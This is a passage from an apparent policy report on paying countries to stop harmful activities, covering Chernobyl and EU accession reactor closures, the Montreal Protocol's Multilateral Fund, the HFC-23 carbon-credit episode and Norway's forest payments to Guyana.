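The EBRD approved a $215 million loan on 7 December. The loan was part of a $1.48 billion package that included a planned $585 million loan from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. Greenpeace's *EBRD Ignores Safety Concerns With Approval Of Chernobyl Replacement Reactors* (2000), a statement opposing the EBRD loan, reported 35 financial and economic conditions. One of the bank's requirements was confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently. Ukraine met this requirement on 15 December, when Kuchma gave the order by video link and staff shut down Unit 3 at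 1.17 p.m.

Other conditions had little to do with Chernobyl. The EBRD wanted Ukraine to prove that its nuclear regulator was independent and to reform the electricity industry. It also wanted electricity prices raised by about 30 percent so that the borrower could repay the debt. Modern Power Systems pointed out that the increase was perhaps politically impossible with a general election a few months away. Kuchma called the conditions "unacceptable", and the bank's deadline of 7 December 2001 passed without an agreement. Ukraine then turned to Russia for help.

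In the end, Ukraine decided to finish both reactors from its own budget, and they started up in 2004. It asked the European lenders only to help fund safety improvements after start-up. NucNet's *EBRD Backs Ukraine's K2-R4 Safety Upgrade* puts the EBRD's loan at $42 million and the planned European Community loan at $83 million. Together, the two loans came to less than a sixth of the $800 million that the EBRD and Euratom had offered in 2000. Ukraine had to bring the reactors up to agreed safety levels before starting them and complete the improvements afterwards.

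The lenders did not default, because Ukraine turned the money down. But they already had the closure they wanted, so they had less reason to compromise over electricity prices than a year earlier. Ukraine could have avoided this by settling all the loan conditions before it shut Unit 3. A grant that depended only on the closure would have been simpler still, because a lender that expects repayment will always have conditions of its own.

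### Closure as a condition of joining the European Union

The other eight reactors were at Ignalina in Lithuania, Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Bohunice in Slovakia. The two at Ignalina were the same type as Chernobyl's, and the other six were an early Soviet pressurised-water design. None had the massive steel and concrete containment that stops radiation escaping in an accident, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). The European Union considered upgrading them to Western standards uneconomic and made their closure a condition of membership.

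Unlike the Chernobyl memorandum, the accession treaties were binding and fixed closure dates. They also committed the European Union to help with the cost. In the protocol on Ignalina, the Union promised "adequate additional Community assistance" beyond 2006, without naming a total or an end date. Lithuanian officials took this to mean that the Union would keep paying for cost increases. The table shows what happened at each plant, including Chernobyl.

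| Plant | Reactors stopped | End date for dismantling | Replacement of the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl 1 and 3 | 1996, 2000 | Reactors still standing | Two reactors finished mainly with Ukraine's own money |
| Kozloduy 1–4 | Two in 2002, two in 2006 | 2030 (2016 plan) | EU energy aid; two newer reactors on the site kept running |
| Ignalina 1 and 2 | 2004, 2009 | 2049, previously 2038 and 2029 | EU energy aid; no nuclear power left |
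| Bohunice V1 (two reactors) | 2006, 2008 | 2025 (2016 plan) | EU energy aid; newer reactors on the site kept running |

From 1999 to 2020 the European Union allocated €3.8 billion to Lithuania (€1.8 billion), Bulgaria (€1.1 billion) and Slovakia (€0.8 billion). Until 2013 the programmes paid for energy projects as well as decommissioning. After that, the countries had to seek money for energy projects from the Union's general regional funds.

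Assistance to Lithuania will total €2.2 billion by the end of 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025). Of this, €1.9 billion is for decommissioning, so only about €0.3 billion went to replacing the lost electricity. In September 2025 the Commission proposed another €678 million for 2028 to 2034 (*Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the nuclear decommissioning assistance programme*, 2025).

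### Lithuania's referendum of 2008

On 31 December 2006, Bulgaria shut the last two reactors it had agreed to close. It joined the European Union the next day, so the Union could withhold membership almost until the closures were complete. Lithuania and Slovakia, however, received the main reward, membership, in May 2004, while all their reactors were still running. Lithuania then tried to renegotiate.

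Ignalina was producing about 70 percent of Lithuania's electricity, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group. The government wanted to run the second reactor until 2012 or 2013, by which time it hoped to have alternatives such as a power link with Sweden. On 12 October 2008 it held a referendum on an extension. With nearly all votes counted, 91.5 percent were in favour, but turnout was 47.9 percent, below the 50 percent needed for a valid result (Dawn's *Lithuanian govt fails to win public support for N-plant*).

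Prime Minister Gediminas Kirkilas said he would keep pressing for an extension. He also said Lithuania might have to disobey the European Union if the bloc did not help secure the country's energy supply, according to UNIAN's *Lithuania wants to keep Chernobyl-style nuclear plant*. The referendum was only consultative. EPERN, a university network that studies elections, called an extension a clear violation of the accession treaty.

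The referendum may have been partly a bargaining tactic. The president regretted that voters had missed a chance to support Lithuania's negotiators in talks on making up for the lost energy, according to BNS's *Lithuanian president regrets failure of referendum on N-plant lifespan extension*. Kirkilas's government lost the parliamentary election held on the same day. Lithuania shut the reactor on 31 December 2009, as the treaty required.

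In the model's terms, Lithuania complied because it still faced a large penalty F. The Commission can take a member state to the European Court of Justice, which can impose fines. As a small new member, Lithuania also needed the other members' goodwill on many matters, and it would need decommissioning aid for decades. Ukraine and the G7 had no court to turn to and dealt with each other on fewer matters.

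### Whether membership or money did the work

The prospect of European Union membership was probably decisive in closing the eight accession reactors. Membership offered access to the EU's market and budget and a say in its laws, which were worth far more than the decommissioning funds. The earlier history of Kozloduy supports this. Bulgaria shut the oldest reactors in 1991 when international inspectors told it to, but restarted them a year later without correcting several design faults. In 1995 it restarted another, saying it needed the power for the winter. Bulgaria still needed electricity a decade later, but by then it could not have joined the EU if it had kept the reactors.

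In 1995 American experts provisionally named Chernobyl, Kozloduy, Ignalina and Kola, in north-western Russia, as the four most dangerous plants. All the reactors at Chernobyl and Ignalina have closed, as have the four oldest at Kozloduy, but Kola is still running. Nobody offered Russia EU membership or paid it to close the plant. This is some evidence that the other reactors would probably not have closed without such incentives, although Russia was also much better able to resist Western pressure than Ukraine, Lithuania and Bulgaria.

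Chernobyl shows that a country may close a plant without being offered EU membership, but Ukraine was giving up less. It had only two working reactors left there when it signed, and parliament had already voted once to close them. Ukraine also needed foreign money for the site whatever it did with Unit 3. According to the EBRD, stabilising the wrecked reactor and building the new shelter cost €2.1 billion, and foreign governments paid much of it. They might have been less willing to pay if Ukraine had still been running a reactor next door.

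The aid may have affected how the accession countries accepted the demand to close their reactors more than whether they accepted it. None of the three had saved enough to dismantle its plant, and the aid let their governments present closure as a shared burden. But all three shut their reactors even though the European Union never promised to pay the whole cost.

### Paying for a stop and paying for completion

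A reactor shutdown happens on a particular date and is easy to verify because the plant stops supplying electricity. Dismantling the plant then takes decades. The European Union supported both with the same kind of aid, but it could refuse a country membership or punish a member only over the shutdown. After that, the incentive to finish dismantling had to come from how the EU paid the aid.

The EU's payments gave the recipients little reason to hurry. WISE's *EU assistance decommissioning nuclear plants Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia* summarises the auditors' first report, from 2011, in which they found slow progress, insufficient money and no full assessment of the work needed. In their second report, in 2016, they concluded that the programmes "have not created the right incentives for timely and cost-effective decommissioning". Workers had dismantled turbine halls and other equipment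 outside the reactor buildings, but had done only minor work inside them. Nearly all of the 18 key projects the auditors sampled were late, some by about ten years.

The estimated cost for the three plants had grown from €4.1 billion in 2010 to €5.7 billion in 2015, and it would double if it included permanent disposal of the spent fuel. Most of the increase was in Lithuania, whose estimate rose by 67 percent to €3.4 billion. Nobody had identified funding for €1.6 billion of that.

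One late project could delay many others. Lithuania could not empty Ignalina's reactors until it had a storage facility for the spent fuel, and the facility was ten years behind schedule. By the end of 2014 the wait had added more than €61 million in maintenance costs. The auditors blamed contract disputes, poor supervision and incomplete records of how the plant had been built. Some delay was unavoidable, since no one had ever dismantled a reactor of Ignalina's type. Lithuania has since moved all the spent fuel out of the reactor buildings.

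But Lithuania also bore little of the cost of delay. By 2015 it had supplied about 14 percent of the money allocated to the work, and the European Union had supplied the rest. If a year's delay costs 100, of which 40 is wages for people who live near the plant, then at that share the Lithuanian budget pays 14 and local workers receive 40. More generally, a country loses from delay only when its share of the cost is greater than the share that goes on local wages. This counts all the wages as a gain, which is reasonable only if the workers would struggle to find other jobs.

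At Ignalina, the auditors warned that European money might pay for more jobs than the work needed. The plant had 3,517 staff at the end of 2004 and still had 2,127 in 2015, about a third of them on maintenance. Bulgaria and Slovakia could move staff to the newer reactors next door, but Lithuania had none. The auditors also found that Lithuania had spent part of its own decommissioning fund on making electricity and heating cheaper, and that only €4 million was left in the fund at the start of 2016.

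From 2014 the European Union required each country to have a full financing plan and a detailed decommissioning plan before it could get new money. The auditors found that the Commission had not checked these plans adequately when it approved the funding. They recommended that the three countries pay a larger share and that the special programmes end after 2020. The Commission had said in 2011 that it did not foresee any aid beyond 2020, but the European Union extended all three programmes.

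A half-dismantled nuclear plant is dangerous, so a threat to stop paying is hard to believe. Lithuania also used the law to strengthen its bargaining position. Until June 2014, it prohibited the irreversible termination of operations at Ignalina's first reactor unless it had secured the money for the dismantling work. By then, the reactor had not run for almost a decade.

In its 2025 evaluation the Commission concluded that a national share was necessary but not sufficient, and that making the member state responsible for overruns and delays would have a greater effect. One way to do this is to pay a fixed sum for each completed stage, so that the recipient bears any extra cost and keeps any saving. But someone has to set the sum in advance. If the European Union had offered Lithuania the €2.0 billion estimated in 2010, Lithuania would have faced an overrun of almost €1.4 billion by 2015.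 A government that foresaw this risk would have refused the terms or demanded much more. Fixed payments are therefore better suited to stages that engineers have done before, such as clearing a turbine hall, than to the first dismantling of a graphite reactor core.

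## Paying for the end of ozone-depleting gases, and the HFC-23 credits that backfired

Since 1991, industrialised countries have paid developing countries to stop making and using gases that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They pay through the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. The Fund usually fixes its price per kilogram of gas in advance, whereas the European Union paid most of the cost of dismantling reactors even as that cost rose. Developing countries have a very good record of compliance, though scientists have found large unreported emissions of one banned gas. In the 2000s, a separate carbon market began paying some of the same factories to destroy a waste gas called HFC-23. The payments were far higher than the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories responded by producing more of it.

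### Who pays and who qualifies

The treaty first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Many factories replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, or with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments then extended the treaty to the replacements, adding HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Developing countries get later deadlines. They had until 2010 to give up CFCs, while industrialised countries had until 1996.

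A developing country qualifies for money if it makes and uses less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year, according to IIR's *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*. China is the largest producer and consumer of HCFCs, but it qualifies because the limit is per person. Industrialised members contribute to the fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues.

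An Executive Committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries decides how to spend the Multilateral Fund's money, and neither group can outvote the other. Three United Nations agencies and the World Bank run most of the projects. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) shows that the committee approved $153 million over two meetings, including $17 million for the agencies' own costs.

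Members agree on a new budget every three years, after an expert panel estimates what developing countries need in order to comply. Budgets listed by the Multilateral Fund stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023. The table shows the last three budgets, in millions of dollars.

| Period | Total budget | New contributions | Carried over, and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 540 | 475 | 65 |
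| 2024–2026 | 965 | 526 | 439 |
| 2027–2029 | 695 | 360 | 335 |

The panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Members agreed on a budget in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat reports. It covers 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. New contributions fell by almost a third from the previous period.

Underpayment has legal as well as practical consequences. If a developing country cannot comply because the financial help is inadequate, it may notify the other members, who then cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the matter. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, had to keep their treaty whether or not the American money arrived.

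### What counts as an incremental cost

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which its committee has spent decades defining. For a factory that uses HFCs, they include new equipment, a limited period of higher operating costs, patents, and safety measures for flammable replacements. For a factory that makes HFCs, they include profits lost when it closes, compensation for displaced workers, and dismantling the plant. Countries can also claim for training customs officers and repair technicians.

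The committee caps most of these payments by weight. A factory that makes home refrigerators can receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFC it gives up, of which up to $5.75 can cover higher running costs. A factory that uses 50 tonnes a year can therefore receive at most $688,000. The limit is 32 percent higher for small manufacturers of cooling equipment, because they have fewer kilograms over which to spread the price of a new machine.

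The Fund also pays small countries more per kilogram. A country whose repair workshops use 100 tonnes of HFCs a year can receive $170,000 for a 10 percent cut, or $17 a kilogram, while larger countries generally get up to $5.10. The Fund allows up to $30,000 to verify such a small country's HFC use, which is more than a sixth of what it pays for the cut. UNEP describes a procedure for choosing countries that have not been checked before.

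The Fund pays only a recipient's incremental costs, so the recipient has no profit to lose by breaking its commitments. The Fund therefore also depends on penalties, the prospect of later funding and the recipient's wish to remain in good standing under the treaty.

Payment by the kilogram also gives a country a reason to use more before its baseline is measured. When members agreed in September 2007 to phase out HCFCs faster, they set the baseline as the average for 2009 and 2010, so countries had more than a year's notice. The committee reduced this incentive by refusing to pay for factories built after the agreement. It was less strict with HFCs. Members agreed on the phase-down in October 2016, but most developing countries can claim payment for capacity that existed before January 2020, so a company had more than three years to build an eligible factory. It's hard to tell how many did,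 because demand for cooling was growing anyway.

The Fund may also pay the same factory more than once. A company that was paid to replace CFCs with HCFCs, and then HCFCs with HFCs, can claim again for replacing the HFCs. This is expensive but defensible, since the company did what governments wanted each time. Companies that switched to HFCs at their own expense can claim too, which gives companies one less reason to wait for a subsidy before switching.

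### From single factories to national agreements

In its early years the Fund mostly paid for projects at individual factories. An agency could convert a factory as planned and still fail to reduce national consumption, because a competitor could expand and use the gas the first factory had given up. So from the late 1990s the committee began signing agreements that covered a whole country or industry. The government accepts an annual limit, and the committee releases the money in installments.

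To get a tranche of HCFC funding, a government must confirm that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas, as a UNEP text of a revised agreement shows. Under rules that UNEP reported in 2016, it must also have spent at least a fifth of the previous tranche. The same rules hold back at least a tenth of the money for the repair trade until the last tranche, which leaves the Fund something to withhold at the end.

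The agreements also allow the committee to deduct money for missed targets. Several set the rate at $180 per excess kilogram, weighted by how much damage the gas does to ozone compared with CFC-11. HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, does about a twentieth of the damage, so a country can lose about $10 per actual kilogram, or $90,000 for exceeding its limit by 9 tonnes. This deduction is the penalty F in the model. If giving up a kilogram costs $5, a $10 deduction deters cheating when the chance of detection is at least one half. However, the committee is not obliged to make the deduction, which weakens the threat.

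China's agreement to stop making HCFCs is the largest example. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports that China made 92 percent of all HCFCs produced in developing countries. In April 2013 the Fund promised China up to $380 million to end production by 2030 (UNEP, *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances*, 2013). The table shows the treaty's limits (World Bank, 2013) beside the payments.

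| Year | Production limit, compared with the 2009–2010 average | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No increase | $95 million over four years for the first stage |
| 2015 | 10% lower | Part of the first stage |
| 2020 | 35% lower | Later stages, from the remaining $285 million |
| 2025 | 67.5% lower | Third tranche of the second stage, considered in December 2024 |
| 2030 | Almost complete phase-out | Last of the $380 million |

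The first stage was to remove 47,000 tonnes of yearly production at about $2 a kilogram. It accounted for a quarter of the money but only a tenth of the reduction, so the terms were generous at the start. Separately, China received $265 million for reducing its use of HCFCs by 2015. Before approving the third tranche of the second stage, the Executive Committee reviewed a verification report on China's 2023 production. This is close to payment in arrears, with a delay of about a year.

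The agreement also required China to close idle factories. This did not reduce production immediately, but it stopped companies from restarting those factories when others shut and prices rose.

### The Fund, the trade ban and cheaper substitutes

According to their own figures, all 142 developing countries had met the deadline for phasing out CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out worldwide. It is hard to say how much of this the Fund caused, because the treaty also restricted trade, and substitutes became available at the same time.

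The treaty bars members from trading the controlled gases with non-members. Once the main producers had joined, a country that imported its CFCs had to join or risk losing its supply. The ban was less of a threat to China and India, which could make CFCs themselves and had huge home markets. Both stayed out until after members agreed in 1990 to create the Fund, with China joining in 1991 and India in 1992. The money was therefore probably decisive for these two countries, whose growth could have undone everyone else's cuts, but the trade ban may have been enough for many smaller ones.

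Some chemical companies organised in support of the CFC phase-out because the substitutes they made were more profitable, according to *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements* (Roginko, 1994). Roginko distinguishes compliance that a treaty causes from compliance that merely coincides with it. Industrialised countries gave up CFCs without compensation, so rich economies could clearly bear the cost. A refrigerator factory in a poor country had to make the same technical change with less capital and sometimes without access to the patents.

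Some companies still convert more than the Fund pays for. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that Brazilian manufacturers have converted entire product lines and begun further conversions with their own money. UNIDO, which runs some of the projects, takes this as proof that the funding prompts companies to convert. It might equally mean that companies would have made some of the paid conversions without the funding. No group of developing countries went without the Fund, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

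UNEP's 2025 report lists countries that were late in requesting tranches of their funding, but the agencies involved expected no effect on compliance. Apparently these countries did not depend on each payment arriving on time. The Fund probably sped up the phase-out in developing countries by years, while also paying for some changes that the market would have brought anyway.

### Russia's money from outside the treaty

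In 1995 Russia and several neighbouring states said they would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. Russia was in economic crisis, but the treaty classed it as an industrialised country, so it could not get money from the Fund. It got help instead from the Global Environment Facility (an international fund for several environmental treaties), the World Bank, and the American and Danish governments.

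The Global Environment Facility made its continued funding depend on favourable reports from the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, which reviews whether members are complying. This was a reward from outside the treaty for complying with it. The committee, which had the expertise but no money to spend, judged whether Russia had done enough, so the Facility did not have to.

Russia ended CFC production in 2000, almost five years after its deadline. The money seems to have mattered more in Russia than in countries that were on course to comply anyway, since Russia had already missed the deadline without it. But its industry had also shrunk, which made the factories easier to close.

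Such an arrangement works only while both sides trust the committee. In July 2026 members faced a possible vote over one of its seats. According to UNEP's record of the meeting, a vote would have marked their first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's forty years.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

China had also agreed in 1999 to stop making CFCs in return for $150 million. It closed five factories in 2007, well before the 2010 deadline. According to a notice reposted by Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group, the closures cut yearly production from a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998 to about 550 tonnes, for use in asthma inhalers. By 2010 members reported almost no CFC production anywhere.

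CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make foam, stays in the atmosphere for about half a century. Old foam still leaks it, but without new production its concentration should fall steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

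In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and the team ran weather models backwards to find where the air had been. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because most of the world has no station close enough.

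In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the permitted alternative, an HCFC. China was restricting the supply of that HCFC under its later agreement with the Fund, and the restrictions may have made illegal use of CFC-11 more profitable.

National reporting had missed the production because governments can report only what they know about, and illegal factories do not declare their output. The Fund's inspectors had checked the declared factories, which were closed. As with North Korea's centrifuges, inspecting declared sites could not reveal undeclared ones. Air samples detect emissions from both, but they show only a regional total, and in this case the rise in emissions was published about five years after it began.

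Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, though the illegal operations they reported were too small to account for the emissions. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found the same pattern in eastern China, where emissions of related chemicals had started falling a year or two earlier. Illegal production had therefore probably stopped, possibly because of the publicity and the inspections. Much of the gas is still inside foam and will leak out over decades.

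The payments for CFCs had ended by then, so the Fund could not withhold them. China was still due money for HCFCs, which gave the other members some influence. But the detection depended on a few measuring stations that scientists were running for research, and the treaty had no network of its own. In 2026 the Fund decided to pay for pilot monitoring projects (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). But that November the treaty's members failed to agree on how host countries would operate new stations.

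### Why HFC-23 was worth more than the refrigerant

A factory that makes HCFC-22 also produces a small amount of HFC-23. This gas does not harm the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries used to release it into the air, although burning it at high temperature cost well under one euro per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

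The Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, offered payment for destroying HFC-23. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that it kept out of the air. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own emission limits. A tonne of HFC-23 then counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

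Suppose a factory makes Q tonnes of HCFC-22 and produces w tonnes of HFC-23 with each. If a credit sells for P and destruction costs d per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the factory's profit from its waste is

11,700 × w × Q × (P − d).

The profit rises with both w and Q, and the factory controls both. It can produce more waste per tonne by running the process less carefully, or more waste in total by making more refrigerant. The table shows the result for one tonne of HCFC-22 if a credit sells for €10 and destruction costs €0.20.

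| HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22 | Credits | Revenue | Cost of destruction | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | €1,170 | €23 | €1,147 |
| 3% | 351 | €3,510 | €70 | €3,440 |

A manager who let the waste rate rise from 1 to 3 percent would earn almost €2,300 more per tonne of refrigerant. At the higher rate, a factory that spent €1,000 making each tonne could give the refrigerant away and still profit. These prices are illustrative, but Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He also valued all the expected HFC-23 credits at up to €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

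China took 65 percent of its factories' revenue from these credits as a levy. The factory in the 3 percent row would still make a profit of about €1,160 a tonne after the levy. The levy gave the government a reason not to require HFC-23 destruction by law, since a factory cannot easily claim credits for something the law already requires. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, so the carbon market was rewarding production that the Montreal Protocol was meant to end.

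### What the factories did

The carbon market's rule-makers had foreseen some of this. A factory could claim credits only if it had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. It could not claim for more HCFC-22 than it had made in its best year of that period, or for a waste rate above its historical rate, capped at 3 percent. These limits followed the precaution of using a baseline from before the money was on offer, and they kept factories from expanding indefinitely to earn credits. But a factory could still gain by producing as much as the limits allowed.

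Lambert Schneider tested this in 2011 with the monitoring data that registered projects had to publish. Factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it than when they could. Their total production of HCFC-22 also seemed to depend mainly on the credit rules. The waste rate varies for technical reasons, but these would not normally change just as a crediting period began or ended. Schneider concluded that some of the claimed reductions were probably not real, since the factories would not have produced the gas without the payment.

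Russia's projects provide a clearer before-and-after comparison. They used Joint Implementation, a similar Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries, which gave the host government more control over the rules. The projects at first limited how much waste gas they could claim credits for, but later dropped the limits. In *Nature Climate Change* in 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. Every project increased its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the increase. Differences in technology between factories cannot explain the result, because the same factories were operating before and after the change.

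The payments did get factories to install equipment and destroy gas they would otherwise have released. But the scheme paid for each tonne destroyed, at a price unrelated to the cost of destroying it, and the factories could choose how much gas they produced. Paying AI developers to abandon projects would carry a similar risk, because they could start projects just to be paid for abandoning them.

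### After the credits lost their market

In 2011 the European Union, the main buyer, barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. The Clean Development Mechanism's board also cut the maximum waste rate for new claims from 3 percent to 1 percent. In the example above, the lower rate would remove two thirds of the revenue without changing the cost of destroying a tonne. By the end of 2012 credit prices in general had collapsed, so even a factory that could still claim credits would earn little from them.

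The destruction equipment was still there, but running it cost money. China subsidised these costs at its factories for several years. In 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense. The order suggests that a legal requirement could have replaced the credits much earlier, because destroying the gas cost little compared with the value of the refrigerant.

The Multilateral Fund had missed an opportunity to require Chinese factories to destroy HFC-23. In its 2013 agreement with the Fund to end HCFC production, China agreed only to "make best efforts" to limit the climate impact of by-products, and EIA's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation* pointed out that this did not oblige factories to destroy the gas. HCFC-22 production will continue after 2030 because the treaty's limits do not cover HCFC-22 used to make other chemicals, such as the plastic in non-stick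 pans.

In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that global HFC-23 emissions had risen to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, then the highest on record and equivalent to more than 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions should have fallen by almost 90 percent between 2015 and 2017 if the subsidies and orders had worked as China and India reported. Ben Adam and colleagues found in 2024 that emissions had peaked at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fallen to 14,000 in 2023, still several times what governments were reporting.

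The most likely explanation for the gap is that some factories were destroying much less HFC-23 than they claimed. The measurements from eastern China support this explanation, but they cannot identify the factories responsible. The end of the credits does not by itself explain the gap, because many newer factories had never qualified for them. Some HFC-23 may also come from other processes, though Adam and colleagues thought these were a minor source.

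Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC and HFC factories as far as practicable. The Multilateral Fund can now pay developing countries the incremental cost of doing so, which removes the large profit that distorted the carbon market. Verification remains a problem. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed the gap between reported and measured emissions, asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily.

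## Payments for standing forests and unburnt fields, with comparison groups

Since 2008 Norway has promised Brazil, Indonesia and Guyana more than $2 billion for protecting their tropical forests. Researchers have estimated how much forest Guyana would have lost without the money. In Uganda and India, economists chose at random which villages would be offered payment, so they could directly compare villages with and without the offer. The payments roughly halved tree loss in Uganda. In India, paying the full sum afterwards had no detectable effect, but paying part of it in advance reduced field burning.

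Norway's agreements are part of REDD+, a United Nations framework under which richer countries pay developing countries to reduce carbon emissions from clearing and thinning forests.

### How Norway priced Guyana's forest

Forest covers about 85 percent of Guyana, and very little of it disappears each year. In November 2009 Norway offered up to $250 million over five years to keep it that way. The Governments of Guyana and Norway's *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) set the maximum yearly payment with a formula:

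(reference rate − actual rate) × forest area × 367 tons of CO₂ per hectare × $5 per ton.

The reference rate of forest loss was 0.45 percent a year. If Guyana lost 0.3 percent of its 15 million hectares in a year, the formula would credit it with saving 22,500 hectares, or about 8.3 million tons of CO₂, worth $41.3 million.

The negotiators reached 0.45 percent by averaging an estimate of Guyana's rate (0.3 percent) with the rate for tropical countries that were losing forest (0.6 percent). Both rates were far too high for Guyana. Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) put the average over the previous twenty years at 0.022 percent. In the first reporting period under the agreement, the rate was 0.056 percent, more than twice that average. The table applies the formula to this rate, again assuming 15 million hectares of forest.

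| Reference rate | Where it came from | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 2009 agreement | $108 million |
| 0.275% | 2011 revision | $60 million |
| 0.022% | Guyana's own twenty-year average | Nothing |

*Guyana* (2016), from Norway's Ministry of the Environment, gives a reason for setting a generous baseline. A country that has barely touched its forest can earn nothing from a baseline set at its own past rate of clearing, and loggers and miners may move there when other countries restrict clearing. But a generous baseline means paying the country for avoiding a future increase, and nobody can observe whether that increase would have happened.

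In their revised note of 2011, quoted by Kaieteur News (2011), the two governments admitted that the formula alone would make Guyana "eligible for significant payments even if it were to increase its deforestation". They therefore added a rule that the payment would shrink once the deforestation rate rose above 0.056 percent and reach zero at 0.1 percent. This gave Guyana a reason to limit clearing, although the 0.056 percent came from a year in which it already knew that money was on offer. Rising gold prices are a more likely explanation for that year's extra clearing than a plan to inflate the baseline.

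Norway paid Guyana after outside auditors had checked the results. It also paid for Guyana to build a monitoring system based on satellite and aircraft images. The system showed that small gold mines caused more than four fifths of the deforestation. Some of the money rewarded better forest governance, which is harder to measure. The Government of Guyana's *Explanatory Note 1* says that most, but not all, of the payments depended on performance.

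By the end of 2016 Norway had paid about $150 million. A final payment in December 2019 added $43.9 million, according to Stabroek News' *Norway completes $9.1B final payment under forest accord* (2019). The total was about $194 million, probably because Norway had capped its support at 1.5 billion kroner and the krone had fallen against the dollar.

Guyana waited much longer to use the money. Norway had sent about $80 million of it to the Inter-American Development Bank for a hydroelectric plant at Amaila Falls, but the project stalled. Usher (2022), in *Norway finally releases climate forest payment earned by Guyana a decade ago*, reports that Norway released 600 million kroner in 2022 for solar power, as payment for results Guyana had achieved in 2011 and 2012. A government that discounts the future heavily would have valued such a payment at only a fraction of its face value.

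### What Guyana would have lost without the money

*Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) estimates the effect of payments by comparing Guyana with a "synthetic" Guyana that received none. The synthetic version was built from forest data for similar countries, including Suriname and Gabon, and figures on mining, farming and population. From 2010 to 2015, the real Guyana lost 35 percent less tree cover than the synthetic one, a difference that kept 12.8 million tons of CO₂ out of the air. As gold mining expanded across the region, the rate of tree loss rose in the synthetic Guyana but stayed fairly steady in the real one.

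At $5 a ton, $194 million should have bought about 39 million tons. If the estimate is right, only a third of that was additional, so Norway paid about $15 for each additional ton. This is still cheaper than most ways of cutting emissions.

The estimate depends on the quality of the comparison. Tim Laing, an economist who has studied the programme, pointed out that newer mining methods extract more gold from less land, so mining profits may be a poor guide to how much forest miners would have cleared. He also questioned how the payments could have worked, since Guyana spent little of the money during those years. The government may have restrained miners to earn the money, but the satellite data cannot show whether it did.

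Roopsind and colleagues also found that tree loss more than doubled after 2015 and exceeded the synthetic Guyana's in 2016. Guyana's Forestry Commission disputed this in Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019). The researchers had used images with 30-metre resolution, which did not distinguish trees killed by weather from those people had cut. The Commission used sharper images and found that deforestation had stayed low. Norway's environment ministry also blamed a powerful El Niño, which damaged forests across South America in 2016.

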